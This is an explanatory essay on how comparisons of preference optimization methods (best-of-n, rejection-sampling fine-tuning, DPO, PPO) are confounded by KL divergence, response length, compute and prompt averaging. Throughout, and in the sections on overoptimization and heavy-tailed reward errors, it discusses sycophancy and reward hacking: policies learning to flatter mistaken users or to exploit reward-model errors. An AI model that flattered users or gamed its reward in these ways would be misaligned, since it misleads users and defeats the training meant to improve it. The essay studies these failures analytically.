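# Confounds in comparisons of preference optimization algorithms

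## The methods being compared and the usual yardstick

Preference optimization is a stage of language-model training that uses judgments about which of two responses is better. It normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and it shapes much of the tone and helpfulness that people notice in a chatbot. Four methods are common in the research: best-of-n sampling, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Developers rarely use just one, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern models as going through SFT and then some mixture of the other techniques.

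Researchers compare these methods partly to find out which gives the better model for the money and partly to learn where bad behavior comes from. Suppose a model trained with PPO flatters its users more than a model trained with DPO. PPO may have some flaw that causes flattery. Or the PPO model may have been trained for longer, or with a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, and DPO would have produced just as much flattery if optimized as strongly. The extra optimization would then be a confound, meaning a difference between the two models, other than the one under study, that could produce the gap by itself.

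This has come up in research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Sharma and colleagues observed that optimizing Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, more strongly against a model of human preferences was enough to increase some sycophantic features. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites this result as background to its own experiments. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) criticize the evidence in this area for being mostly observational and often leaving open whether the learned reward, the optimization algorithm or some interaction of the two is responsible.

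### Preference pairs and the shared objective

These methods start from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better response. In the standard recipe, the SFT model generates both responses and a person picks one. To turn these picks into numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden score r and the chance that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A one-point gap means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a two-point gap means an 88% chance. A reward model is a network, often the SFT model with a new output layer that produces a single number, trained so that its scores make the observed picks as likely as possible. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt would not change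 the predicted choices.

For the next step it helps to think of a language model as a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The model as it stood before preference optimization is the reference policy. PPO and DPO both aim for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average reward of π's responses − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the reward model's average score. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, and β sets how much the drift costs. A large β keeps the model close to home. (Shapira and colleagues write the penalty with 1/β, so in their paper a larger β means a harder push.)

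KL divergence, the measure of drift, is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the log of the trained policy's probability divided by the reference policy's:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a user who believes that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon and asks for more details. Suppose the reference policy has only four possible responses, each with probability 0.25. One plays along with the mistake and three correct it in different words. After training, the agreeable response has probability 0.7 and each correction has 0.1. Then

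KL = 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.25) + 3 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.72 − 0.27 ≈ 0.45 nats.

Identical policies have a KL of zero. KL depends on the order of the two policies, so it isn't strictly a distance, though people often call it one. Swapping the policies in the same example gives 0.43.

The policy that maximizes the shared objective multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. For this prompt, suppose raters prefer the agreeable response to any correction 73% of the time, so the reward model gives it 1 point and each correction 0. With β at 0.51, the multiplier for the agreeable response is about 7, which gives it a probability of 0.7 and each of the three corrections 0.1. Always agreeing would receive the full point of reward but incur a penalty of 0.71, for a net of 0.29. The optimal policy nets 0.47, and the unchanged reference policy nets 0.25.

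### What each method does to one prompt

Best-of-n draws n responses to each question from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model, and gives the user the highest-scoring one. On the Great Wall prompt, the user gets the agreeable response whenever it appears at least once in the n draws, so its probability rises from 25% with one draw to 44% with two, 68% with four and 90% with eight. The policy needs no training, though someone still has to collect preference pairs and train the reward model. However, the system must generate n responses at inference for every question, for as long as it is in service. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, calls this impractical even for moderate n. Its dialogue baseline drew 128 responses per query, the point where the paper found that the gains leveled off.

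Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) samples and selects responses the same way, but on a set of training prompts, and then fine-tunes the model to imitate the selected responses. If the trainers keep the best of four draws and the model imitates them perfectly, which real fine-tuning never achieves, it will agree with the Great Wall user 68% of the time from a single draw. The sampling happens once per round, the training is ordinary SFT, and afterwards each query needs only one response. RFT requires prompts and a way to select responses. This can be a reward model, but work on reasoning often just checks the answer. In *B-STaR* (2024), for example, RFT means fine-tuning on sampled responses that got the answer right. The selection rule also matters. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, taking the best response to each prompt gives one training example per prompt,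 while taking the five best responses overall drops one prompt and uses another twice.

DPO draws no responses during training and fits no separate reward model. It runs the formula for the best policy backwards. If that policy is the reference policy times exp(r/β), rescaled, then the reward must equal β × ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, and the constant cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only gaps. So the policy's own probabilities can stand in for reward scores. For each preference pair, the loss is

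−ln σ( β ln[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the implied preference is 50%. Once the policy reaches 0.7 for the agreeable response and 0.1 for a correction, the log-ratios are 1.03 and −0.92. Their gap times 0.51 is about 1, which gives an implied preference of 73%. This matches the raters' preference, so the policy needs no further change. DPO has then reached the same policy that the shared objective gives, provided that the pairs covered all four responses. Results on real data are less neat. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, and Lambert notes that the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses often both fall, with the rejected one falling further. The lost probability has to go to responses that are in neither the chosen nor the rejected column of the data.

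DPO trains directly on preference pairs. Ideally, the reference policy generates the responses in these pairs, but people often reuse public datasets generated by another model. Training uses two networks, the policy and a frozen copy of the reference policy. If the reference probabilities are computed in advance, only the policy needs to be loaded during training.

PPO takes the most work of the four. It needs preference pairs to train a reward model, and then a supply of prompts. The current policy writes a response, and the reward model scores it. A penalty is then subtracted from the score, equal to β times the log-ratio between the current policy and the reference. Another network, the value model, predicts how much reward to expect from each point in the response. The update makes tokens more likely if they led to more reward than predicted, and less likely if they led to less. A clipping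 rule keeps each update small. The updated policy then writes the next batch. On the Great Wall prompt, about a quarter of the early responses are agreeable. These earn more reward than predicted, so their share grows until the penalty cancels the gain, ideally at 70%.

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) reports that standard PPO uses 41.43 GB of memory per GPU on a machine with eight A100s, with four networks loaded and two of them in training. GRPO, a popular relative of PPO, drops the value model and scores each response against others to the same prompt, but it still has to generate text one token after another during training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the structural difference from DPO, which doesn't generate text during training and so avoids a wait within each response that parallel hardware cannot remove.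 At inference, a PPO model uses the same compute as a DPO or RFT model because each generates one response per query.

RFT and PPO both sample responses, score them and use the scores in training. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's chat models of that year, distinguishes them by breadth and depth. RFT draws many responses per prompt from the policy as it stood at the start of the round, while PPO draws one from the policy as updated by the previous step. Meta used only RFT for its first versions, then ran PPO on top of it for later ones.

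The term "rejection sampling" covers two different methods. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, use it for best-of-n at inference, with no additional training. So do Shapira and colleagues. In *Llama 2* it means fine-tuning on the selected samples, which is also called RAFT, as *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two methods correctly but then wrongly cites WebGPT as an example of the fine-tuning kind. Readers can tell which method was used by checking whether the policy's weights changed. Without that check, "rejection sampling beat reinforcement learning" might mean that a simple form of training beat a complicated one, or that a system using 64 times as much compute on every question gave better answers.

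### The reward–KL frontier

Every method above made the model more sycophantic on the Great Wall prompt because all of them used the same preferences, which favored the agreeable response. The size of the increase depended on the settings. In the table, the rows with a β give the exact optimum of the shared objective, which real PPO and DPO runs only approximate. Because the agreeable response earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, its probability is also the average reward.

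| Setting | Probability of agreeing (= average reward) | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.25 | 0 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| β = 1 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| β = 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.12 |

Best-of-2 produced 44% agreement and a PPO run at β = 0.25 produced 95%, but the PPO run also moved the policy more than ten times as far, so the gap doesn't show that PPO itself causes more sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under either kind of optimization, a trait becomes more common if it is overrepresented among the responses that the reward favors most. Both β and n control the strength of the optimization, while the bias itself has to come from the reward.

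Plot the rows with KL on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical, and they form one curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. This is a reward–KL frontier: the highest reward a method reaches at each level of KL. Best-of-n belongs on the chart even though it changes no weights, because the responses it returns have a distribution of their own, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) makes the same point about comparing it with PPO. (In practice a formula supplies the KL for best-of-n, while trained models need an estimate from samples.)

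In a matched-KL comparison, the higher curve on such a chart belongs to the method that got more reward for the same drift. The chart can also be read at a fixed reward, to compare how far each method drifted to reach it. A method that ended with probabilities of 0.7 for the agreeable response and 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 for the three corrections would still have a reward of 0.70, but its KL would be 0.62, so its point would sit to the right of the curve. The extra drift would come from changing the relative probabilities of the corrections, which does not raise the reward.

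Drawing a frontier takes many training runs. Rafailov and colleagues used 22 for a small task in which GPT-2-large continued the openings of movie reviews and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They varied the setting that controls how conservative each method is, using a target KL of 3, 6, 9 or 12 for PPO and a β of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5 for DPO. After every 100 training steps, they plotted the average reward against the average KL on test prompts. DPO had the highest reward at every KL, even compared with a version of PPO that had direct access to the true reward.

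That is a strong result, but the task was easy and the measurement depended on a reward that everyone could agree on. The same team had no such reward for their summarization experiment, so they reported win rates at different sampling temperatures and no longer plotted KL. At its best temperature, DPO won 61% of comparisons, against 57% for PPO at its best. Later comparisons have tended to find DPO behind. Lambert, surveying them in 2026, puts DPO and its variants "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, and considers the choice among DPO-style algorithms far less important than the starting model and the data.

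### Why KL

The reward on the vertical axis usually comes from a learned model, and pushing up a learned score eventually lowers real quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this problem, called overoptimization, in reinforcement learning, DPO and best-of-n. If every method eventually lowers quality this way, a fair comparison has to control how far each one optimizes the score.

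Using KL to measure drift has some mathematical justification. A theorem in *TMS* (2026) shows that the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by no more than the square root of twice the KL, averaged over prompts. For the Great Wall prompt, the limit is 0.94, and the probability of agreeing changed by 0.45. However, the limit reaches 1, and so rules out nothing, when KL reaches half a nat. A sharper form of the theorem reaches 1 at 2 nats. The PPO runs in the DPO paper had KL targets of 3 to 12 nats, so the case for KL at the drifts people study has to come from experiments.

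The best of these concerns a related problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning a new one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with dozens of hyperparameter settings. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO copies kept more of their old abilities. The team then trained a small network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, and plotted forgetting against KL. Both methods fell on a single curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. When they used SFT with labels chosen to solve the task with the least possible KL, the network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. In that setting, at least, the choice of method affected forgetting only through how far it moved the model.

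The fit is weaker for large models. The same kind of curve accounted for 71% of the variation in the Qwen experiments, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the shortfall to noisy estimates. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting, which is about a quarter of the variation on a straight-line fit, and some of its models had a larger KL without forgetting more. Both papers measure KL in the swapped order, from the original model to the trained one. KL is worth checking first, but other causes could account for a substantial part of the variation, and two policies with equal KL can still have moved in different directions.

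The WebGPT paper's comparison of PPO with best-of-n sampling has several confounds. Nakano and colleagues used both methods to optimize a 175-billion-parameter model against the same reward model. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the SFT baseline's 68% of the time, and the PPO model's answers only 58% of the time. The team did not conclude that PPO was the worse optimizer. Best-of-64 used far more computation per question, and it could visit many more websites and judge them with hindsight. The reward model had been trained mostly on answers from the baseline and best-of-n, which may have made it harder for best-of-n to exploit than for PPO. PPO also needed hyperparameter tuning, which best-of-n did not. The two percentages also don't measure how far either policy had moved from the baseline. Tuning the baseline's number of training passes and sampling temperature was enough to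 close much of the gap the team had first seen between it and PPO.

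## What equal KL divergence does and does not hold constant

Researchers use KL divergence in three ways. They use it as a distance, to describe how far a trained policy has drifted from the reference policy. They use it as a budget, to limit that drift and rank methods by how much reward they get for the same drift. They also use it as a proxy for how much a method has optimized the reward.

A policy can move farther from the reference and use more of its KL budget without agreeing with the user more often. The Great Wall policy that also reshuffled the corrections ended at 0.62 nats instead of 0.45, but its rate of agreement was no higher. Someone who wants to know whether PPO itself causes flattery, or whether the PPO run just pushed harder, needs a measure of how far training pushed the policy toward flattery. KL is a worse measure of that than of distance from the reference or budget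 used.

The DPO paper's frontier, an early matched-KL comparison, used KL as a budget. Rafailov and colleagues argued that a slightly higher reward is not necessarily worth a much higher KL, and wrote that DPO's tradeoff on the movie-review task "strictly dominates" PPO's. This is sound as a claim about efficiency on that task. PPO and DPO share an objective, which has a single best frontier, so a PPO curve below DPO's means that PPO got less reward than it could have at the same KL. But for the same reason, a PPO model and a DPO model at 6 nats were not under equal pressure from the reward.

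### PPO against best-of-n

The case against using KL to measure the amount of optimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked with GPT-3 models, mostly using a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as ground truth. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the policy against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO, with no KL penalty in nearly all the PPO runs.

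With both methods the true score rose and then fell. The team described the curves in terms of d, the square root of KL. They used the square root because KL behaves like a squared distance when the moves are small. On the Great Wall prompt, raising the agreeable response from 25% to 30% costs 0.006 nats, and raising it to 35% costs 0.025, about four times as much for twice the shift. The fitted curves were

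best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

PPO: R = d (a − b ln d)

Here R is the gain in true score over the reference policy. The values of a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a sets how steeply the score climbs at first, and b sets how quickly overoptimization reduces it. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The PPO formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails when the policy has drifted very little from the reference, as the team acknowledges.

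A hypothetical example shows how these shapes affect a matched-KL comparison. Suppose a is 1 for best-of-n and 0.6 for PPO, and b is 0.25 for both.

| KL, in nats | True gain with best-of-n | True gain with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

Which method scores higher depends on the KL divergence chosen for the comparison. Best-of-n is ahead at 4 nats, but PPO is ahead at 9, where best-of-n is well past its peak and PPO has not yet reached its own. Their peak scores are almost the same, 1.00 for best-of-n and 1.01 for PPO, which peaks at about 16 nats.

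In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the true score and to lower it. They attribute this to how the methods search. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy, and its KL grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. So at equal KL, a PPO model will tend to show both less improvement and less reward hacking than a best-of-n policy. A safety comparison at matched KL could therefore make PPO seem to resist reward hacking when it has only optimized the reward less.

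The methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. But PPO started with a larger gap between its proxy and true scores, and later reached a higher true score than best-of-n did.

They concluded that researchers should not use KL to compare the amount of optimization across algorithms, and gave two reasons besides the curves. A policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward, which adds KL without optimizing anything. A very small, well-targeted change can also alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL.

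Changes that don't affect reward can add a lot of KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy ends one response in a hundred with "I hope this helps!" and training makes the policy do it every time, changing nothing else. The KL divergence from the reference is then ln 100, or 4.6 nats, on every prompt. In general, if the reference policy does something with probability p, a policy that always does it has a KL divergence of at least −ln p nats from the reference. A lemma by Shenfeld and colleagues shows that sampling from the reference and discarding the failures achieves this minimum, because it keeps the remaining responses in the same proportions. A reward model whose scores don't depend on sign-offs would give both policies the same average reward, although the 4.6 nats between them is more than the lowest KL target in the DPO paper.

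Gao and colleagues object only to using KL to compare different methods. KL worked well for comparing PPO runs. Runs with different KL penalties fell on the same curve of true score against KL, so a penalty acted much like early stopping. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true score at nearly the same KL. However, the team used mostly default PPO settings in a single environment and warned that the penalty result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. A better-tuned PPO might need less KL for the same amount of optimization, which would narrow the gap with best-of-n.

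### The case for a common budget

Researchers mostly kept using KL to compare methods anyway. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used Gao and colleagues' setup, with KL as the budget for comparing online and offline training. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) calls it "customary" to compare methods by their win rate at a given KL, and *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks variants of DPO on a chart of win rate against KL.

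One practical argument for comparing methods at equal KL is that giving them all the same β is worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. At the same β, IPO generally ended with a lower KL than the other two methods, and the smallest model ended with a much higher KL than the larger ones. For all three methods, quality as judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as KL grew. The PPO formula from 2022 fitted these curves with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, which is the best-of-n shape, fitted about as well as the PPO formula, so the experiment does not show which of the two 2022 curves DPO resembles.

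The theoretical argument is stronger. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling on the true reward that any policy can gain from a given KL, whatever the method behind it. They assume that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and that the reference policy chooses responses without regard to reward. For a policy with a KL of K, and for any positive number t, the gain is then at most

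K/t + tσ²/2

This is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives an upper bound of σ√(2K). At a KL of two nats, true reward can therefore rise by at most two standard deviations, and doubling that rise requires at least eight nats. The proof does not depend on whether the policy came from PPO, DPO or best-of-n, which is about the best argument for using KL as a common measure.

It is only a ceiling on the gain, and the amount of preference data sets another. With M comparisons, only some of which bear on any one prompt, this second ceiling grows with the square root of the logarithm of M. Two methods at equal KL can therefore have different ceilings if one had more preference data. Aouad and colleagues tested the data ceiling with up to 300,000 comparisons, using best-of-n and an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights 8,192 samples from the reference policy. Under both methods,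 the peak true reward grew with the data as predicted. However, neither method trains a policy, and Gao and colleagues found the problem in policy training.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2026) includes trained policies. It replaces the ceiling with an exact formula for the reward gain of the best policy under the shared objective. The gain equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The Great Wall example matches this formula. The optimal policy's KL was 0.45 in the usual direction and 0.43 in the other, and multiplying their sum by the β of 0.51 gives 0.45, which is the rise in average reward from 0.25 to 0.70. A rearranged version of the formula requires only scored samples from the reference policy, so researchers can draw the best possible frontier before they train anything.

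On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n came close to the optimum for a given KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. This is probably the most useful recent test of KL as an axis for comparing methods, because it compares each method with a fixed optimum and not just with the other methods tested. The results also agree with the 2022 finding that PPO improves less at a given KL.

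I think equal KL divergence holds the drift budget constant but not the amount of optimization. Monteiro Paes and colleagues can say how much more reward a PPO run could have earned for the same drift, and that shortfall is a fair criticism of PPO if drift itself does harm. But if a PPO model at some KL earns only as much reward as an ideal policy earns at half that KL, comparing it with best-of-n at equal KL compares a weakly optimized policy with a strongly optimized one.

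The digit-sorting experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues offers encouraging evidence that KL is a good measure of harmful drift. KL in the order used for matched-KL comparisons accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting, nearly as much as KL in the swapped order. Measures of change in the weights accounted for between 34% and 58%, and measures of change in the internal activations for little more than half. Shenfeld and colleagues also fine-tuned a network on outputs from one trained by reinforcement learning. It had the same tradeoff between accuracy on the new task and forgetting as its teacher, so the network's final distribution mattered more than the algorithm that produced it.

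Tests on larger models give less support to a link between KL and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured drift and forgetting in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Higher KL went with more forgetting on one dataset, but on the other, a biomedical one, models with higher KL often lost less of their ability to follow instructions. Each correlation rests on only six data points, so I wouldn't put much weight on its sign. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a study of models learning from other models, found that the learning rate affected forgetting far more than the source of the training text did. KL could still be the link, since a higher learning rate may cause more forgetting by moving the policy further.

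### What can differ at the same KL

Swapping two probabilities in the 0.45-nat Great Wall policy produces a new policy that gives one of the corrections 0.7 and the agreeable response 0.1. The KL is still 0.45 nats because the reference policy gives all four responses the same probability. The original policy misleads the user 70% of the time and the new one 10% of the time, but they have the same position on the horizontal axis.

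*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows this formally. In its example, the reference policy splits nearly all its probability evenly between responses a and b, and the KL limit is ln 2 (0.69 nats), which equally allows a trained policy to put almost all its probability on a or on b. Users would be far better off with a, but reinforcement learning on a learned reward leads to b, because the pairs that people compared were distributed very differently from the reference policy's responses, which skewed the learned reward. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that KL penalties in general limit how much reward a policy can gain but don't distinguish legitimate gains from reward hacking.

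The KL divergence required to make a bad behavior habitual depends on how common it already was. Lambert notes that KL in the usual order becomes large when the new model often produces what the reference model considered unlikely. By the −ln p rule, turning a response that the reference policy gives once in 22,000 tries into its only response requires 10 nats. Making the Great Wall policy agree every time takes only 1.39 nats, because it already agreed a quarter of the time. The same KL budget therefore limits rare behaviors more tightly than common faults such as flattery. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues on similar grounds that distance alone cannot rank methods by how vulnerable they are to reward hacking. A policy can move far from the reference in directions where the scorer is accurate, or start exploiting the scorer's errors after only a small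 change.

A policy can also lose diversity while staying close to the reference in KL, by concentrating on a narrow set of high-reward responses, as *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) points out. If the reference policy has 1,000 equally likely good answers, a policy that always gives the same one has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference. Two of the four KL targets for PPO in the DPO paper were higher than that.

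If a reward model makes extreme errors, a policy can exploit them even at a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain nonsense response once in a billion tries, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. A policy that produces it 1% of the time gains about 100 points of average reward with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model, even under a KL penalty. The reward models it tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, where this doesn't happen, so for now the proof is more a warning about future rewards than an explanation of published results.

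#### Averaging over prompts

Published KL figures are averages over a set of prompts. A policy that moves 0.1 nats on every prompt has the same average as one that moves 10 nats on 1% of prompts and nowhere else.

The two policies would behave very differently in use. On the Great Wall prompt, 0.1 nats is enough to raise the probability of the agreeable response from 25% to about 46%, so the evenly changed policy is a bit more flattering everywhere. The other policy matches the reference on 99% of prompts, and on the remaining 1% it gives answers the reference would almost never give. If that 1% consists of requests for dangerous instructions, or of questions from people in distress, the difference would matter a great deal to a safety team.

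Concentrating the drift on fewer prompts also lowers the maximum possible reward gain. If the σ√(2K) ceiling is applied to each prompt separately, with the same σ throughout, a drift of 0.1 nats on every prompt allows an average gain of up to 0.45σ. Putting all the drift on 1% of prompts allows only a tenth of that. Two methods with the same average KL could therefore differ tenfold in their maximum possible gain because they distribute the drift differently.

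An average over test prompts can also miss a change entirely. Aouad and colleagues used 128 test prompts, a reasonable number when each prompt gets thousands of responses. If a policy had changed on only 1% of prompts, a random test set of that size would contain none of them 28% of the time, and the measured KL would be zero. Publishing the highest per-prompt values along with the mean would reveal some changes confined to a few prompts, and it requires no further measurements.

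#### Response length

The KL of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' contributions. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) states that, for responses of a fixed length, this sum equals the length times the average KL per token. Papers differ in which of the two they report. The DPO paper used the sum, and the context-distillation study that retested forgetting used the per-token average.

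Preference optimization often changes response length, so policies with the same sequence-level KL can differ in how far they drift per token. A policy that writes 100 tokens and drifts 0.1 nats on each has a sequence-level KL of 10 nats. So does a policy that writes 400 tokens and drifts 0.025 nats on each, a quarter as much. Matching per-token KL has the opposite problem, because a policy can lower its average by adding a long passage that follows predictably from what it has already written, without changing the rest of the answer.

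Equal KL doesn't equalize how much policies rely on length either. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues checked how well response length predicted the log-ratio between the trained and reference policies, the quantity that KL averages. Some correlation is expected because longer responses add more terms to the log-ratio. But length was a better predictor in small models than in large ones, and at small KL budgets than at large ones. They guess that a policy with little room to change relies on simple features first. If that's right, a comparison at low KL will partly measure which method started relying on length sooner.

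#### Compute

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n needed 60,000 responses to a question to reach about 10 nats, and each further nat multiplies that number by about 2.7. A PPO policy at 10 nats generates one response, so matching the two methods on KL leaves a 60,000-fold difference in the compute used to answer, though PPO also uses compute beforehand for training. Tang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not treat compute as a main factor.

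### Other horizontal axes

The proxy score is the natural alternative for matching how strongly each method optimized, since PPO and best-of-n are both designed to raise it. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that the two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score than by KL divergence. Because the scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, they shifted each model's scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and rescaled them on a held-out set of labels.

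The proxy score can mislead even within one method. In the same experiments, PPO with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy score at a given KL than PPO without one, but the true score was no better. The penalty therefore seems to lower the true score when runs are compared at equal proxy scores, but to have no effect on it when they are compared at equal KL. Comparing PPO with DPO is harder, because DPO never optimizes a separate reward model. A researcher can score DPO's responses with PPO's reward model, but only PPO was trained to maximize that score, so at equal scores, more of PPO's is likely to come from exploiting errors in that particular model.

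To compare sycophancy in PPO and DPO models, I would want to see it plotted against both KL and proxy score. If PPO models are more sycophantic at equal KL and also at equal proxy score, a difference in optimization pressure becomes a much less likely explanation. If the gap appears on only one chart, the conclusion depends on the choice of axis, and the paper should say so.

Compute is the right measure for someone who has to pay for it, but which method uses less depends on how many questions the model will answer. Suppose a PPO run takes as much compute as generating 100 million responses. Best-of-100 generates 99 more responses per question than the PPO policy does, so it uses less compute in total for roughly the first million questions and more after that. Compute also doesn't measure how far the policy moved, since a run that diverged and a run that barely learned can use the same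 amount.

Training steps are a poor basis for comparison, partly because best-of-n has none. For PPO, the KL after a given number of steps depends on the penalty and the model. In the 2022 experiments, the larger policy had drifted less than the smaller one after the same number of steps. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that under loose constraints, most of their largest models performed best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse, so when two runs of equal length end, one can still be improving while the other is already getting worse.

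Comparisons still commonly use equal training time. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) trained PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO for five epochs each, with a learning rate for PPO ten times DPO's. The researchers adjusted PPO's penalty to keep its KL below 6, because above that the model began to refuse many more harmless requests, and they ran the other three methods at fixed values of β. If PPO refuses less than DPO in such a comparison, a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the KL cap.

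## Measuring KL: a formula for best-of-n, samples for trained models

A KL cap or a matched-KL chart is only as reliable as the KL figures it uses. The figure for best-of-n comes from a formula and the figure for a trained model comes from samples, so a chart that includes both plots values with different kinds of error on the same horizontal axis.

### The best-of-n formula

The formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

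To derive it, rank every response the reference policy could give to a prompt from worst to best by reward. Let u be a response's percentile, so that u = 0.9 means the response beats 90% of what the reference policy produces. A single draw from the reference policy is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the highest of n draws, and the highest falls below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's probability density at u is therefore n uⁿ⁻¹, against 1 for an ordinary draw. KL is the average log of that ratio over winning responses:

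KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u among winners)

The average of ln u among winners is −1/n, and substituting it gives the formula.

The result doesn't depend on the prompt or on how good the reward model is. A reward model that ranked responses in an arbitrary fixed order would produce the same KL as a perfect one. The same reasoning limits how often the winner can beat a fresh response from the reference policy, as judged by the reward model that picked it. The best of all n + 1 draws is one of the original n at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

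| n | KL by the formula, in nats | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

Going from 1,000 responses to 60,000 adds about four nats of KL. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) stopped at 12,500 responses, or 8.4 nats, because generating and scoring that many for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of A100 GPU time. The largest KL target for PPO in the DPO paper was 12 nats, and best-of-n would need about 440,000 responses per question to reach it. A best-of-n frontier therefore usually covers only the low end of the KL range that a PPO run can cover. PPO also tends to use more KL than best-of-n for the same gain.

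### Where the formula overstates drift

The derivation assumes that no two draws are the same response. Real policies repeat responses, especially short ones, and a duplicate adds nothing to the selection. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper bound on KL, and that the gap between the bound and the true value can grow without limit.

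Their simplest example has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. At n = 64, the policy almost always gives the better response. Its KL from the reference is then about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the most it can reach for any n. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps increasing with n.

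Now suppose a chart compares this best-of-64 policy with a model trained to give the better response every time. The two policies are practically identical. But the researcher estimates the trained model's KL from samples, which gives 0.69, and uses the formula for best-of-64, which gives 3.17. The trained model seems to have reached the same reward with less than a quarter of the drift.

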